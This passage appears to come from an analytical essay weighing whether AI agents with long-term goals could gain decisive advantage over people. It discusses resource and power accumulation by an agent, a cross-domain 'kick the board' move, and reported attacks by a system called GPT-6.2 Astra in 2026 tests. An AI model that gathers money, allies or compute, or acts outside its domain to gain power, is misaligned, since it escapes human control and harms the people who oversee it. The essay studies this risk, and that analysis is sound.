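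Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a related view in their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology". They think the world's unpredictability limits how well anyone can do some tasks, and that skilled people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that humans became powerful mostly through technology, not changes in their brains, and that people can limit how much power they give to AI systems.

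One reply is that a plan can span several domains without taking long. Kasparov could have kicked Deep Blue off the table in a second, and doing so would have crossed from chess into the physical world. The difficulty of predicting events years ahead does little to prevent plans that combine domains and finish within hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy did.

A long-term plan also doesn't have to depend on a long-range forecast. An agent can gather money, allies or computing power, which are useful in many possible futures, and decide later how to use them. Small advantages can accumulate this way. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. Barak and Edelman could accept this and reply that people with good short-range tools would win their share of the contests too. Their case depends on people being able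 to get comparable help from AI without long-term goals, and noticing in time that they are in a contest.

The 2026 tests are much weaker evidence about this dispute than about how broad one system can be or how well a team can coordinate. Neither the Zero Energy test nor the research test compared a long-range AI planner with people using the same model for short tasks. Fixed rules succeeded in the AutoVend simulation, which fits the view that elaborate planning can add little, but that result doesn't show how much a more competent planner would have gained by looking further ahead.
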